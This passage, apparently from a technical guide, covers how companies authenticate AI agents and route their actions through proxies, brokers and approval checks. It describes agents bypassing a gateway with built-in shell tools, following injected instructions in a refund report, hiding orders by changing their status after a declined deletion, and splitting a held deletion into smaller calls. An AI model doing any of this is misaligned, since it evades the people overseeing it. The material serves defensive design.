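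A company can partly solve this by registering each kind of agent as a separate client, as in the draft's example, where an AI agent has its own client identifier. The tracker could then distinguish the bug finder from the summarizer, but not two copies of the bug finder. Separate registration is impractical for agents that other agents create as they work. Anthropic's version doesn't support clients that register themselves at run time, because the identity provider puts a fixed client identifier in every assertion and the tracker must have that identifier in advance.

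A gateway can remove even this distinction. Posta and colleagues use an open-source proxy called Agentgateway to perform both exchanges, so that each agent program doesn't have to implement them. Dana's client signs in as usual and sends its tool calls to the gateway, which obtains the assertion and the access token. The gateway authenticates to both authorization servers with its own credentials, so "client_id" identifies the gateway. The tracker receives the same "client_id" for every agent behind the gateway, and only the gateway may still be able to tell them apart.

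A good reason to accept this loss is that a gateway on the company's own servers can keep a credential secret. Parecki and colleagues recommend ID-JAG only for "confidential" clients, meaning those that can do this. A program on a laptop usually can't, because anyone with the program can extract a secret built into it, and the draft would send such a client back to the consent screen. The draft isn't entirely consistent on this point, since another of its examples is an email program with no registration at either server.

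But the gateway then becomes a more valuable target. The gateway described in Zuplo's *Cross App Access configuration reference* stores the identity assertion from each user's browser login and uses it when a tool call arrives. An intruder who controlled such a gateway could request tokens for everyone whose stored login was still valid.

### Permission to connect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide for Python developers, *Identity assertion*, describes an ID-JAG as a statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The identity provider makes that decision before the agent sends any commands, and it doesn't see them when they are sent.

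Scopes restrict the connection somewhat. Dana's agent can't close a bug report with "issues.read", but with "issues.write" it can correct a spelling mistake or close every open report, and the assertion would be the same for either action. The draft also allows more structured permissions, and one example only permits reading messages in a chat history. Controlling whether the agent can close a particular report still requires command rules at the proxy or in the tracker.

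The central log has the same limit. MCP's announcement promises one auditable trail across all connected servers, which would fill the gap Parecki describes. An administrator could see that the provider had approved Dana's client for the tracker at 9:14, but not that the agent then changed 200 issues. In the draft's examples, the assertion lasts minutes and the resulting access token lasts 24 hours, so one entry at the identity provider could cover a full day of activity.

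### Agents with nobody signed in

Nobody is there to sign in when the nightly agent starts, but it could reuse an earlier login. Anthropic explains that when a user signs in through her company, Claude gets a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to request new assertions without involving her. A nightly job could run on Dana's login in the same way for as long as the token remained valid, though the tracker would attribute the work to her.

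The Model Context Protocol project treats such machine-to-machine work as a separate case, in which software has to authenticate without a person to give consent. OAuth handles this with the client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates as itself and receives a token that involves no user. The program still has to prove its identity. A password in a configuration file would work, but it would be as easy to copy as an API key.

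Workload identity replaces the stored password with evidence about the running program. With SPIRE, the SPIFFE software from the previous section, it works as follows:

1. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
2. The nightly agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password.
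3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties, such as the user account it runs under or its container image.
4. If the properties match an entry that an administrator registered for "order-repair-agent", the helper gives the agent a short-lived signed document with that name, and renews it as needed.

An authorization server that trusts SPIRE can accept this document instead of a password and issue an access token to "order-repair-agent". The company therefore has no permanent secret to distribute or replace.

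The name can distinguish two agents only if the properties registered for them differ. If the nightly agent and the reporting agent run from the same container image under the same account, and the administrator registered nothing else to separate them, both match the same entry and receive the same identity, so the company has unintentionally created another shared account.

Some agents need both routes. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, chooses between them separately for each MCP server. His example agent uses the employee's authority for one query and its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A backend service, not the agent, sends email after approval. Dana's coding agent could likewise read the tracker as Dana and use its own identity to fetch build logs, which belong to no one in particular.

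### Tying a token to a key

Most access tokens in this process are bearer tokens, which, like API keys, work for anyone who has them. The sender of a token bound to a cryptographic key must also prove possession of that key. OAuth has two standard ways to do this.

In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which RFC 9449 defined in 2023, the client creates a key pair and keeps the private key. With each request, it sends a proof signed with that key. The proof contains the public key, the request's method and address, the time, and a unique number. An attacker who copies a proof therefore can't use it for a different address, and a server that stores the numbers can reject a reused proof.

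The draft for ID-JAG makes DPoP optional. If the client includes a proof when it requests the assertion, an identity provider that supports DPoP checks the proof and adds a fingerprint of the public key to the assertion, in a claim called "cnf" (for confirmation). The tracker's authorization server then requires a new proof from the client. It calculates the fingerprint of the key in that proof and rejects the request unless it matches the fingerprint in the assertion. The authorization server can also bind the access token to the same key, so that the MCP server can require a proof with every tool call.

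A provider that doesn't support DPoP may ignore the proof and return an ordinary assertion. The only sign of this in the response is that the assertion has no "cnf" claim, so Parecki and colleagues tell clients to check for one. Someone testing the system should do the same, and should also check that the tracker returned a bound access token, because the draft makes binding that token optional.

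The other way is mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 applies to OAuth. TLS is the encryption behind secure web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the access token. The MCP server accepts the token only over a connection made with the same certificate.

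A proxy complicates both methods. An identity-aware proxy usually ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the target, so the target never receives the client's certificate directly. The proxy has to check the certificate itself or pass on its details in a way the target can trust. DPoP proofs are sent as ordinary request headers, so the proxy can forward them, but if it changes the request's address, the target needs the original address to check the proof. If a gateway obtains the tokens, they are bound to the gateway's key. Binding then protects against theft of the tokens from the gateway's logs, but the target can't use it to tell which agent made the call.

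Even without a gateway, the proof shows only that the sender could use the private key. On Dana's laptop, her coding agent may share that key with a second agent in the same client. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but any program with permission to use the key can still use the hardware to sign. If the company gives each agent its own key and runs each agent in a sandbox where it can't use the others' keys, a valid proof will identify one agent.

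## Making every agent action pass through the proxy

Dana's coding agent now has a short-lived token for the orders database, and the proxy checks every query the agent sends with it. But the agent can also run commands on her laptop. If an old configuration file there contains a database password, the agent can connect to the database directly, and the proxy will neither check nor log its queries.

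An agent can bypass the proxy even without an attacker. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected an authorization gateway to two agent runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls, but left the runtimes' own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those built-in tools, so the action never went through the gateway. For complete mediation, a company has to decide where to put the proxy and then close the routes around it.

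### Where the proxy can stand

If the orders database refuses direct connections, a proxy in front of it receives every request, whether from Dana's console, an agent or a forgotten script. If the proxy can parse the database's protocol, it can also read the queries. Hoop is a gateway for databases and servers, and its developers say it can block a command that deletes a table, or one that deletes rows without specifying which. But the proxy has no information about the agent's other activity, so once it has returned a customer's address, it can't detect where the agent sends it.

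A proxy at the MCP layer sits between the agent's client and its tool servers. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes one that acts as the tool server toward the agent and as the client toward the real server. Neither program needs modification, because the company only changes the address the agent connects to. The proxy can then inspect tool calls to many target systems, but not commands the agent runs in a built-in shell. Inspecting a call also may not reveal what the tool does after receiving it, since a call to "repair_order" might run one database command or twenty.

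A proxy at the network exit of the agent's machine handles every connection leaving it, including those that shell commands open. Encryption hides the contents, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can read little more than its destination. Google's gateway for agents decrypts the traffic. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* explains that companies that package their own agent software therefore have to install the gateway's root certificate in the package, so that the agent will trust the connection. A proxy at the exit misses actions on the machine itself, such as deleting local files. On Dana's laptop, it would also have to separate the agent's traffic from hers.

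A company that wants to protect one valuable database should start with a proxy in front of it, because that proxy also covers unregistered agents. An MCP proxy is more useful for applying the same rules to many tools, and controlling outbound network traffic limits where an agent can send what it has read. A company can use all three.

### Checking for overlapping tools

Kodathala describes three measures against bypassing the gateway and ranks a configuration check as the weakest. The check is a command-line program that scans the configuration files of common agent runtimes and reports a failure if it finds the gateway registered alongside built-in shell, file or web tools that do the same jobs. Kodathala recommends running it automatically as part of software testing, not just once at setup, so that it catches a tool that someone later switches back on.

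The check would flag the shell that Dana's coding agent uses, but she may have a good reason to keep it, because the agent can't easily run tests without one. The check also covers only the runtimes whose configuration files it can interpret, so it may miss an unfamiliar agent that an engineer installs.

### Making the proxy the only exit

The agent can keep its shell if its network is restricted. Kodathala's second measure puts the agent on an internal network whose only route out is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host machine's files. Shell commands then can't connect directly to the database, and the agent can't open the old configuration file containing the password.

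This is fairly easy to arrange for the nightly agent, which runs on a company server and needs only a few connections. Dana's agent is harder to confine because it needs her source code and runs on her laptop, where she needs ordinary internet access. The company could run her agent in a container with a copy of the code, or on a separate development machine.

An administrator then has to list every destination the agent legitimately needs. Google's gateway blocks all destinations by default and matches server names exactly, with no wildcards. One Google service can have several names, depending on the region and the type of connection, and the administrator has to register each one the agent's software uses. The list also has to include essential services such as logging and monitoring. If the gateway blocks an agent from reaching its language model, the agent may fail to deploy.

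A long list of approved destinations weakens the restriction, because any of them can still receive data the company didn't intend to send. Kodathala also stresses that the network profile is a deployment choice, which the gateway can't guarantee by itself.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker holds the target system's secrets and applies them to approved requests, so the agent never has them. Kodathala considers this the strongest of the three measures. The agent refers to a secret by a placeholder such as "orders-password", and the gateway substitutes the real value only after it has authorized the call. A tool that bypasses the gateway and reaches the database still has no password. By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict on each call. To apply secrets, it must run in an optional mode in which it forwards the call itself.

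In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that runs on the agent's own machine. The agent asks for permission to perform one kind of action, such as sending a certain type of web request to a particular address, and receives a handle that works only in its current session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request's method, host and path, and rejects any authorization header that the agent supplied. If the request's body also has the approved structure, the broker inserts the API key. It also removes any credentials that the target sends back in its response.

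For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself and limits the server, the user and the form of the command. It also checks the server's key, so that nobody can redirect the agent to a different machine with the same name. Jin and colleagues rejected the common alternative of forwarding access to a key, which lets another program sign in with the key without copying it, because the agent would still hold a powerful, general-purpose channel.

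Tests compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. When prompts asked for an API key, the key appeared in the output in every trial of the two direct systems and in none under CapSeal, where the agent never received the key and so couldn't disclose it. None of the three systems leaked an SSH key. The tests used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, so the 100% leakage rate isn't an estimate of how often agents reveal their keys in ordinary use.

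The experiment provides no evidence that a broker such as CapSeal reduces misuse, because none of the three systems completed an unauthorized request. An agent that can ask a broker to read orders can still read orders unrelated to its task, unless a rule prevents it.

CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request that took 0.160 milliseconds without it, and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command that took 7.47. These times are for targets on the same machine, and the SSH figure excludes setting up the connection. Even so, these delays would hardly affect an agent that spends seconds waiting for its language model.

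When Dana's company moves the database password into a broker, it also has to change the password. Otherwise the copy in her old configuration file will keep working.

### A database that accepts only the proxy

The company can restrict the database as well as the agent. In Racioppi's design, the target servers accept connections only from the proxy's workload identity, which the proxy proves through mutual TLS. If the orders database required both the proxy's certificate and a password, someone who found the password on Dana's laptop couldn't use it from there. The certificate requirement would also stop an agent that the company doesn't know about, which checking the settings of known agents would not.

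Racioppi calls the arrangement "non-bypassability", but whether agents can bypass the proxy depends on how thoroughly the company applies it. Every other way to reach the same orders, such as a backup or a copy for reporting, needs a comparable restriction. The company can impose the rule on the bug tracker only if the tracker's operator offers it. Mandato is still being built, and the paper gives an evaluation plan but no measurements.

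### One query through the broker

Suppose Dana asks her coding agent why the refund on order 1042 failed, and the company has set up both a broker and a database that accepts only the proxy. A different credential is in use on each leg of the journey:

| Hop | What travels | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to proxy | A call to the tool "read_order" for order 1042 | A short-lived token that names Dana and the coding agent |
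| Proxy to broker, once the rules allow the call | A request for the secret called "orders-read" | The proxy's own certificate |
| Broker to proxy | The password for a read-only database account | The broker's certificate, which proves that the reply is genuine |
| Proxy to database | The query for order 1042 | The proxy's certificate and the read-only password |
| Database to proxy, and proxy to agent | The order's details | No new credential, since the reply uses the connections already open |

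The agent has only the token. Anyone who stole the token could use it only through the proxy, under the same rules, until it expired. The database password exists in the broker and, briefly, in the proxy's memory. If the broker is part of the proxy, as in Kodathala's design, the two middle hops happen inside one program.

Dana and her agent appear only in the proxy's log, as with any gateway that exchanges tokens for keys. If every agent's queries use the same read-only account, the company has moved a shared credential from the agents to the proxy. It could give the proxy a separate database account for each kind of agent, but would then have more passwords to manage.

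The example combines parts of several designs. CapSeal handles web requests and SSH but not database queries, so the company would need either a broker that supports its database's protocol or a tool server that turns a web request into a query.

### What three products cover

Google, Ping Identity and HYPR sell gateways that cover different agents and different routes. The descriptions of what these gateways can do come mostly from the companies.

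Google's Agent Gateway is for agents that run on Google's cloud, which could include the nightly agent. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, when an agent sends a request, Identity-Aware Proxy checks the agent's identity against Google Cloud's allow and deny rules, and the gateway by default blocks access to tools and servers that the company hasn't registered. The gateway doesn't support Identity-Aware Proxy for requests sent to an agent, and on Google's Agent Runtime service, it governs only two of the methods clients can use to call an agent.

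The setup instructions require the company to attach each agent to a gateway, although the overview describes routing through the gateway as automatic. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* likewise limits coverage to "agents configured to use the gateway". Administrators can require agents to use an approved gateway. The requirement applies when someone creates or updates an agent, so the company has to check agents that were already running. It can't attach a gateway to Agent Runtime agents created before 29 April 2026.

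Google's gateway handles web traffic and can read tool names only in MCP calls. If the company wanted rules for individual tools, it would therefore need to put an MCP server between the nightly agent and the orders database. The agent runs under a default service account unless whoever deploys it explicitly requests an identity for it.

Ping Identity's Agent Privilege is for agents like Dana's, which run on an employee's own computer. *What is Agent Privilege?* lists MCP servers and Git code repositories as the product's two routes for agent actions. Ping covers databases and SSH servers in a separate product for human users. Dana's company could therefore use Agent Privilege for her agent's work in the bug tracker, but not for its direct queries to the orders database.

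On the MCP route, Ping's gateway inserts the tool server's credentials and logs the tool's name and arguments. According to Ping Identity's *Configuring MCP gateways*, an agent uses the gateway only if someone has configured its client with the gateway's address, and the tool server keeps its own address. The company using the gateway therefore has to prevent agents from connecting to the server directly. On the Git route, the company sets GitHub or GitLab to trust certificates that Ping Identity issues for agents, so that it can trace each change to the employee whose agent made it.

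Ping says its records distinguish Dana's actions from her agent's, although the agent has no credential of its own. The distinction presumably depends on which route a request took. If so, a request that the agent made through Dana's ordinary tools would look like hers.

The coverage seems to be widening. By early September, Ping Identity's *Configuring Agent Privilege* described a broader gateway that also handles connections to language models and other agents. Ping announced the offering that month as Enterprise Personal Agent Access and said several large companies were piloting it. Biometric Update's *Ping extends privileged access controls to Claude AI agents* cautions that the protection depends partly on whether a company can keep sensitive resources within the controlled route. Help Net Security's *Ping Identity introduces enterprise security for personal AI agents* claims runtime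 control only in "supported environments", so a buyer should ask which ones those are.

At launch, HYPR's AgentPass mainly reported agents' actions on Windows 11, so a company whose engineers use Windows could learn that an agent had deleted an order but be unable to prevent it. HYPR nevertheless advertises AgentPass as "one control plane, from laptop to tool call".

HYPR's gateway also acts as a credential broker. According to the company's account in Biometric Update, the gateway keeps the credentials for each tool and gives agents short-lived tokens that each work for only one tool. It can discover coding agents on Windows and macOS. A company with Windows laptops could use this feature to find the agents it has to restrict by other means.

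Dana's company could combine Google's gateway for the nightly agent with Ping's or HYPR's for the coding agent. It would still want a proxy directly in front of the orders database, because a request that bypasses the other gateways would have to pass through that proxy.

### What the company takes on

If every agent depends on the proxy, an outage stops them all. The company can run several copies, but they must share some of their records. Kodathala's gateway accepts each signed message only once and counts how often agents use each tool. Copies with separate records could accept a message that another copy had already accepted, and each would apply the usage limit separately.

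A broker, like a gateway that stores employees' login assertions, is a valuable target because it gathers secrets that used to be scattered across laptops and servers. Kodathala concedes that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats the design. Jin and colleagues assume that no attacker has administrator control of the machine their broker runs on. They suggest moving the broker into a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from the operating system, but their prototype doesn't do this. A broker on a dedicated server at least doesn't rely on the security of Dana's laptop.

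Adding a gateway can also make other protections unavailable. For example, Google's threat detection service for Agent Runtime doesn't support agents that use Agent Gateway.

The company also has to choose what the proxy does when it can't get a decision on a request. A proxy that fails closed refuses the request, and one that fails open lets it through. The setting matters mainly when the proxy is running but the service that applies the rules doesn't respond. If the proxy itself is down and is the only route to the database, no request gets through under either setting.

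In early July 2026, the sample settings in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* let a request through if Identity-Aware Proxy did not answer within one second. By early September, Google Cloud had changed the samples to refuse the request instead. A company that copied the July version should check whether its settings still let these requests through. CapSeal also refuses requests when an outside policy service times out. Mandato's design goes further and refuses them when the proxy's list of revoked permissions is too old, because the proxy might otherwise accept a permission the company had just withdrawn.

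Google also offers a dry-run mode that tests access rules without enforcing them, so administrators can see which legitimate requests a new rule would block. They have to remember to turn it off, because requests that break the rules go through until they do.

The company should choose to fail closed for the nightly agent. Failing closed would leave a few order records broken until the next run, whereas failing open would let the agent change orders with no rules applied. If the broker released the password without waiting for a decision, the proxy would even enable those unchecked changes.

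Dana has a stronger case for an exception, since she may need the database most urgently when the proxy is down. The company could give her an emergency login that requires a physical security key, so that her agent can't use it alone, and alert a colleague whenever she signs in with it. The database would have to accept that login without the proxy's certificate, and the company would have to protect the exception as carefully as the proxy.

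## Writing rules for individual commands

Once every command has to go through the proxy, the company needs rules for refusing some of them, and those rules can't depend on the sender's identity alone. If Dana's coding agent follows an instruction hidden in a customer's refund report, it still presents a valid token, and both Dana and the agent may have permission to change orders.

### The confused deputy

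This problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler could write debugging output to a file that the user named. It also had permission to write in its own directory, which held usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that directory, and the compiler overwrote the records.

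The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorizes whoever holds it to write to that file. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

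That remedy requires a program that can keep the two sources apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Developers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which stop the database from treating the input as commands. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, because attackers can endlessly rephrase a malicious instruction to get past a filter.

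He also passes on the principle that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Dana's agent would then have only a customer's permissions while it read the refund report, and those permissions are too few to find a bug that affects many customers. A weaker version would let the agent keep reading orders but require approval for any change it makes after reading a customer's text. Either way, the proxy has to check what a command does as well as who sent it.

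### Turning a request into something a rule can judge

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which they developed at the data company Redpanda. A component called a connector translates each call into five parts:

```text
κ = (A, a, o, x, h)
```

Suppose a faulty import has created 40 duplicate orders, and Dana asks her coding agent to delete them. The connector would fill in the parts as follows:

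- A is the agent, "coding-agent".
- a is the action, deletion.
- o is the resource, the orders table.
- x is the set of arguments, here the 40 order numbers.
- h is trusted information from outside the request, such as the time or whether the company has frozen changes for the holidays.

The agent's identity must come from the surrounding platform, not from the command's arguments, or the agent could choose which rules apply to it. The connector must also cover every operation and field that matters. If the tool has an option the connector doesn't translate, the rules can't account for it, so Millstone and colleagues require the company to block that path or control it some other way.

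An SQL command to delete every order from a particular import doesn't state how many rows it will delete. The proxy could count the matching rows first, but another program might add more before the deletion runs. The company could instead run the command inside a database transaction and roll it back if it affects more than 40 rows. Or it could offer a deletion tool that accepts only a list of order numbers, which the proxy can count in the call. The list would also let a human reviewer check exactly which orders would be deleted.

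### SQL, web requests, tool calls and shells

How well a proxy can fill in the five parts depends on the interface:

| Interface | What the proxy can read | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | The operation, tables, columns and conditions | Changes made by stored functions or triggers that the command sets off |
| HTTP interface | The method, the address and, if the proxy knows the format, the fields in the body | What the application does with them |
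| MCP tool call | The tool's name and its named arguments | What the tool does internally, and the effect of any free-text argument |
| Interactive shell | The text of the command | What scripts and programs do once they start |

SQL has a grammar, so a parser can distinguish a deletion limited to certain rows from one that empties the table. Searching the text for "DELETE" is much less reliable, because it would block a harmless search for customer comments containing that word and miss a call to a stored function that deletes orders but doesn't have "DELETE" in its name. In some databases, even a query that looks read-only can call a function that changes data. The company should therefore list the functions agents may call and give the database account behind the proxy as few permissions as possible. The proxy should refuse any command it can't parse.

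The HTTP method usually distinguishes requests that read data from requests that change it, but only by convention. Someone has to learn what each address does in a given application and update the connector when the application changes.

How easily a proxy can judge an MCP call depends on the tool. A call to "delete_orders" with a list of numbers is easy to judge. A call to "run_sql" contains a whole SQL command in one argument, which the proxy has to parse, and "run_command" runs whatever shell command it is given. Responses are even less structured. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. A proxy that is supposed to remove customers' email addresses from a response has to know where to find them, so for most tools someone would have to write a description of the output.

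The text of a shell command often doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The agent may have just written that script. A list of forbidden commands wouldn't help, because the script can do what those commands do under a harmless name. In an interactive session, a command's effect can also depend on earlier ones. For example, deleting everything in the current directory is safe in a temporary folder but can be disastrous if an earlier command switched to a different one.

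One response is to check a request closer to the point where it takes effect. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the actual object behind a request before deciding whether to allow it, then checks that the operation reaches that same object. This would catch a file name that came to refer to a different file after the decision.

For production systems, a simpler answer is to not give agents a shell. Dana's coding agent could have narrow tools such as "read_order" and "delete_orders", and keep its shell for running tests in a container with no production credentials. When engineers need a query that no tool supports, the company could let agents run read-only SQL on a copy of the database with the customers' details removed. It could then build new tools for the requests that recur.

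### Allow, refuse, hold or alter

A proxy that parses a command can allow it, refuse it, or hold it back from the database until someone outside the agent decides. It can also change the request before it reaches the database or the response before it reaches the agent.

If the proxy alters a response instead of refusing the request, the agent can often still do useful work. For example, if the nightly agent doesn't need customers' delivery notes to repair an order, the proxy can remove that field from every order the agent reads. The agent can still repair orders, but it never sees instructions hidden in the notes.

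Altering a request requires more care. Suppose an agent asks for orders whose status is "failed" or whose total is over $500, and the proxy has to limit it to European orders. If the proxy simply adds its condition to the front, the query becomes:

```sql
region = 'EU' AND status = 'failed' OR total > 500
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so this returns every order over $500 from anywhere. The proxy needs to put parentheses around the agent's original condition. OBPE requires the connector to refuse the call if it can't guarantee that both conditions apply.

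Changing a write is riskier still. The proxy can drop a forbidden field from an update only if leaving it out preserves the stored value, because some interfaces erase whatever the caller omits. OBPE also allows the proxy to lower a number when the connector's description lists lower values as safer. This makes sense for a limit on search results, but lowering a refund could turn a suspicious $500 payment into an incorrect $100 one, so the company should refuse or hold the call.

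An agent may also mistake an altered response for a complete one. If the proxy returns 100 of 400 failed orders, the agent could tell Dana that only 100 orders failed. The proxy could attach a warning, but Millstone and colleagues point out that a warning can reveal that protected data exists. That hardly matters for an ordinary row limit, so the company should include the warning in that case.

### An owner's ceiling and an agent's narrower policy

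The team that builds an agent has a reason to make its rules permissive, so OBPE divides the rules between two policies. The person responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that anyone can do through the proxy. A separate agent policy can only reduce those permissions for a particular agent.

The proxy first finds the rules in each policy that match the call. Millstone and colleagues write D_S for the matching owner rules and D_A for the matching agent rules. The gate, which decides whether the call may proceed, is then:

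```text
g = GateMeet(κ; D_S, D_A) ∈ {deny, defer, permit}
```

Every call starts out denied, and only an owner rule can make it eligible to proceed. Rules from either policy can then tighten the result, and the most restrictive one applies. Deny overrides defer, and defer overrides permit. "Defer" means that the proxy holds the call. The order of the rules does not matter.

The proxy combines alterations in the same way. Suppose the owner lets engineers' tools read up to 500 orders at a time, with each order's number, status and address. The coding agent's policy allows up to 100, with each order's number, status and delivery notes. The agent then gets at most 100 orders, and only the number and status of each, because those are the only fields both policies allow.

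Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, an agent policy can't widen the owner's limits. The proof doesn't show that those limits are sensible. In tests on mock business systems, adding OBPE to agents that already had written instructions cut exposures and forbidden changes from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%.

By default, an agent gets everything the owner allows if it has no policy of its own, or if a mistake in a rule's condition keeps the rule from ever matching. A company could easily overlook this. Dana's company could have the owner policy deny any agent without a registered policy. The owner should also allow only what the company could tolerate if an agent's own rules failed.

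### One deletion, three outcomes

Now suppose that Dana, her coding agent and the nightly agent each ask to delete the same 40 duplicate orders. The owner policy permits all three to delete up to 50 orders in one call. The agents' policies add one rule each, which might look like this in Cedar, the policy language that OBPE uses:

```text
// Coding agent: hold larger deletions
@id("coding_agent_bulk_delete")
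@transform("defer")
@approver("requesting_engineer")
@defer_timeout("600")
permit (principal,
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource is Order)
when { context.row_count > 10 };

// Nightly agent: never delete
@id("nightly_agent_no_delete")
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource is Order);
```

The lines that begin with "@" are OBPE's additions to Cedar. In the first rule, they turn a permission into a hold, name the approver and make the request expire after 600 seconds. The results are:

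| Caller | Owner policy | Agent policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, in her console | Permit | None | The database deletes the orders |
| Coding agent, for Dana | Permit | Defer | The proxy holds the call for Dana's approval |
| Nightly agent | Permit | Deny | The proxy refuses the call |

The callers are treated differently because they have different purposes. Dana chose the orders herself, and she is available to check whether her agent misunderstood her or followed an instruction in a bug report. The nightly agent's job is to correct orders, so a deletion suggests that something has gone wrong, and nobody is awake to review it.

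If the agent's builder changed its policy to allow 500 deletions, the owner's limit of 50 would still apply. If the coding agent instead used Dana's own session, its request would match the first row of the table and the deletion would go through.

### Binding an approval to one operation

The coding agent must not be able to answer the request the proxy sends to Dana. If the request appears in a terminal on her laptop, a program running under her account might answer it or change what she reads. Sending the request to her phone avoids both problems, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

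Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an OpenID standard for asking on a separate device. In this case it would work as follows:

1. The proxy asks the identity provider to contact Dana, with a short message such as "Delete 40 duplicate orders".
2. The provider sends the request to her phone, where she authenticates and accepts or declines.
3. If she accepts, the provider issues a token to the proxy.

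The token shows that Dana agreed to a request, but CIBA doesn't by itself tie her answer to those 40 orders, so the proxy has to. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a single-use approval that contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the action, its target and its parameters. If the agent changes one order number after Dana approves, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the call. The approval also expires and works in only one session.

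In OBPE's design, the proxy stores the whole call and releases that exact copy if the approver agrees, so the agent can't submit a different version. The stored copy must therefore include everything that affects the result. OBPE's public prototype omits the part of a web address after the question mark, where many interfaces put their search conditions. A request to delete orders with the status "duplicate" and one to delete orders with the status "paid" could therefore produce the same stored record. This does no harm in the prototype, which never releases held calls, but a company building on it would have to store the missing part first.

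An approval can also become out of date before the command runs. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message still waiting to be sent when the recipient's contact details change. Similarly, a colleague might mark one of the 40 orders as genuine, not a duplicate, ten minutes after Dana approves the deletion. The proxy should release the deletion promptly, but first check that all 40 orders still have the status they had when she reviewed them.

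The company also has to choose which calls to hold. Instead of a row count, Muruaga uses a score:

```text
I(a) = w_ρ · ρ(a) + w_β · Bl(a) + w_σ · Se(a)
```

The three terms are ratings from 0 to 1 of how irreversible the action is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. The company chooses their weights, and a call that scores above a threshold needs approval. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, deleting 40 orders might rate 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 and score about 0.67, so the proxy would hold it. Permanently erasing one customer's record might rate 1.0, 0.1 and 0.5 and score only 0.53, so the proxy would let it through because its small scale offsets its irreversibility. A company using such a score should therefore add a separate rule for irreversible actions.

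### How carefully people review requests

Approval is useful only if Dana reads what she approves. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't establish why, but heavier users of agents may both approve more actions and encounter more problems. The sample came partly from LinkedIn and the developers described their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

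For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same request may be tired rather than satisfied, so software shouldn't turn those approvals into a standing permission. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. Otherwise, if Dana declines the deletion, her agent might hide the orders by changing their status, which has much the same effect.

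In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The policies they wrote in advance blocked less than either individual approvals or an automated reviewer. This weakens the case for having each employee write rules for their own agent. A data owner has more time and knowledge of the data, but the experiment didn't test policies written by data owners.

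Poorly designed prompts make careful review harder. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of agents' file problems that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without making its effect clear. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

Otsuka and colleagues object that human consent through CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. If the nightly agent corrected 300 orders and each approval took 20 seconds, someone would have to spend 100 minutes on a phone every night, and would probably stop reading well before the end. This problem arises when every action needs approval, so a company can reserve approvals for rare actions with large effects, and display the 40 order numbers instead of the SQL.

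It can also reduce the need for approval by making actions reversible. If "delete_orders" moved orders to an archive for 30 days, the company could let the coding agent use it without approval up to a higher limit. Developers seem to favor this approach. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were about making agents' work bounded, observable or reversible.

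### When allowed calls add up

Under the coding agent's rule, the proxy holds a deletion of 40 orders but would allow four deletions of ten. The agent could split the deletion this way without being under attack, because splitting a large request is an ordinary way to get past an error.

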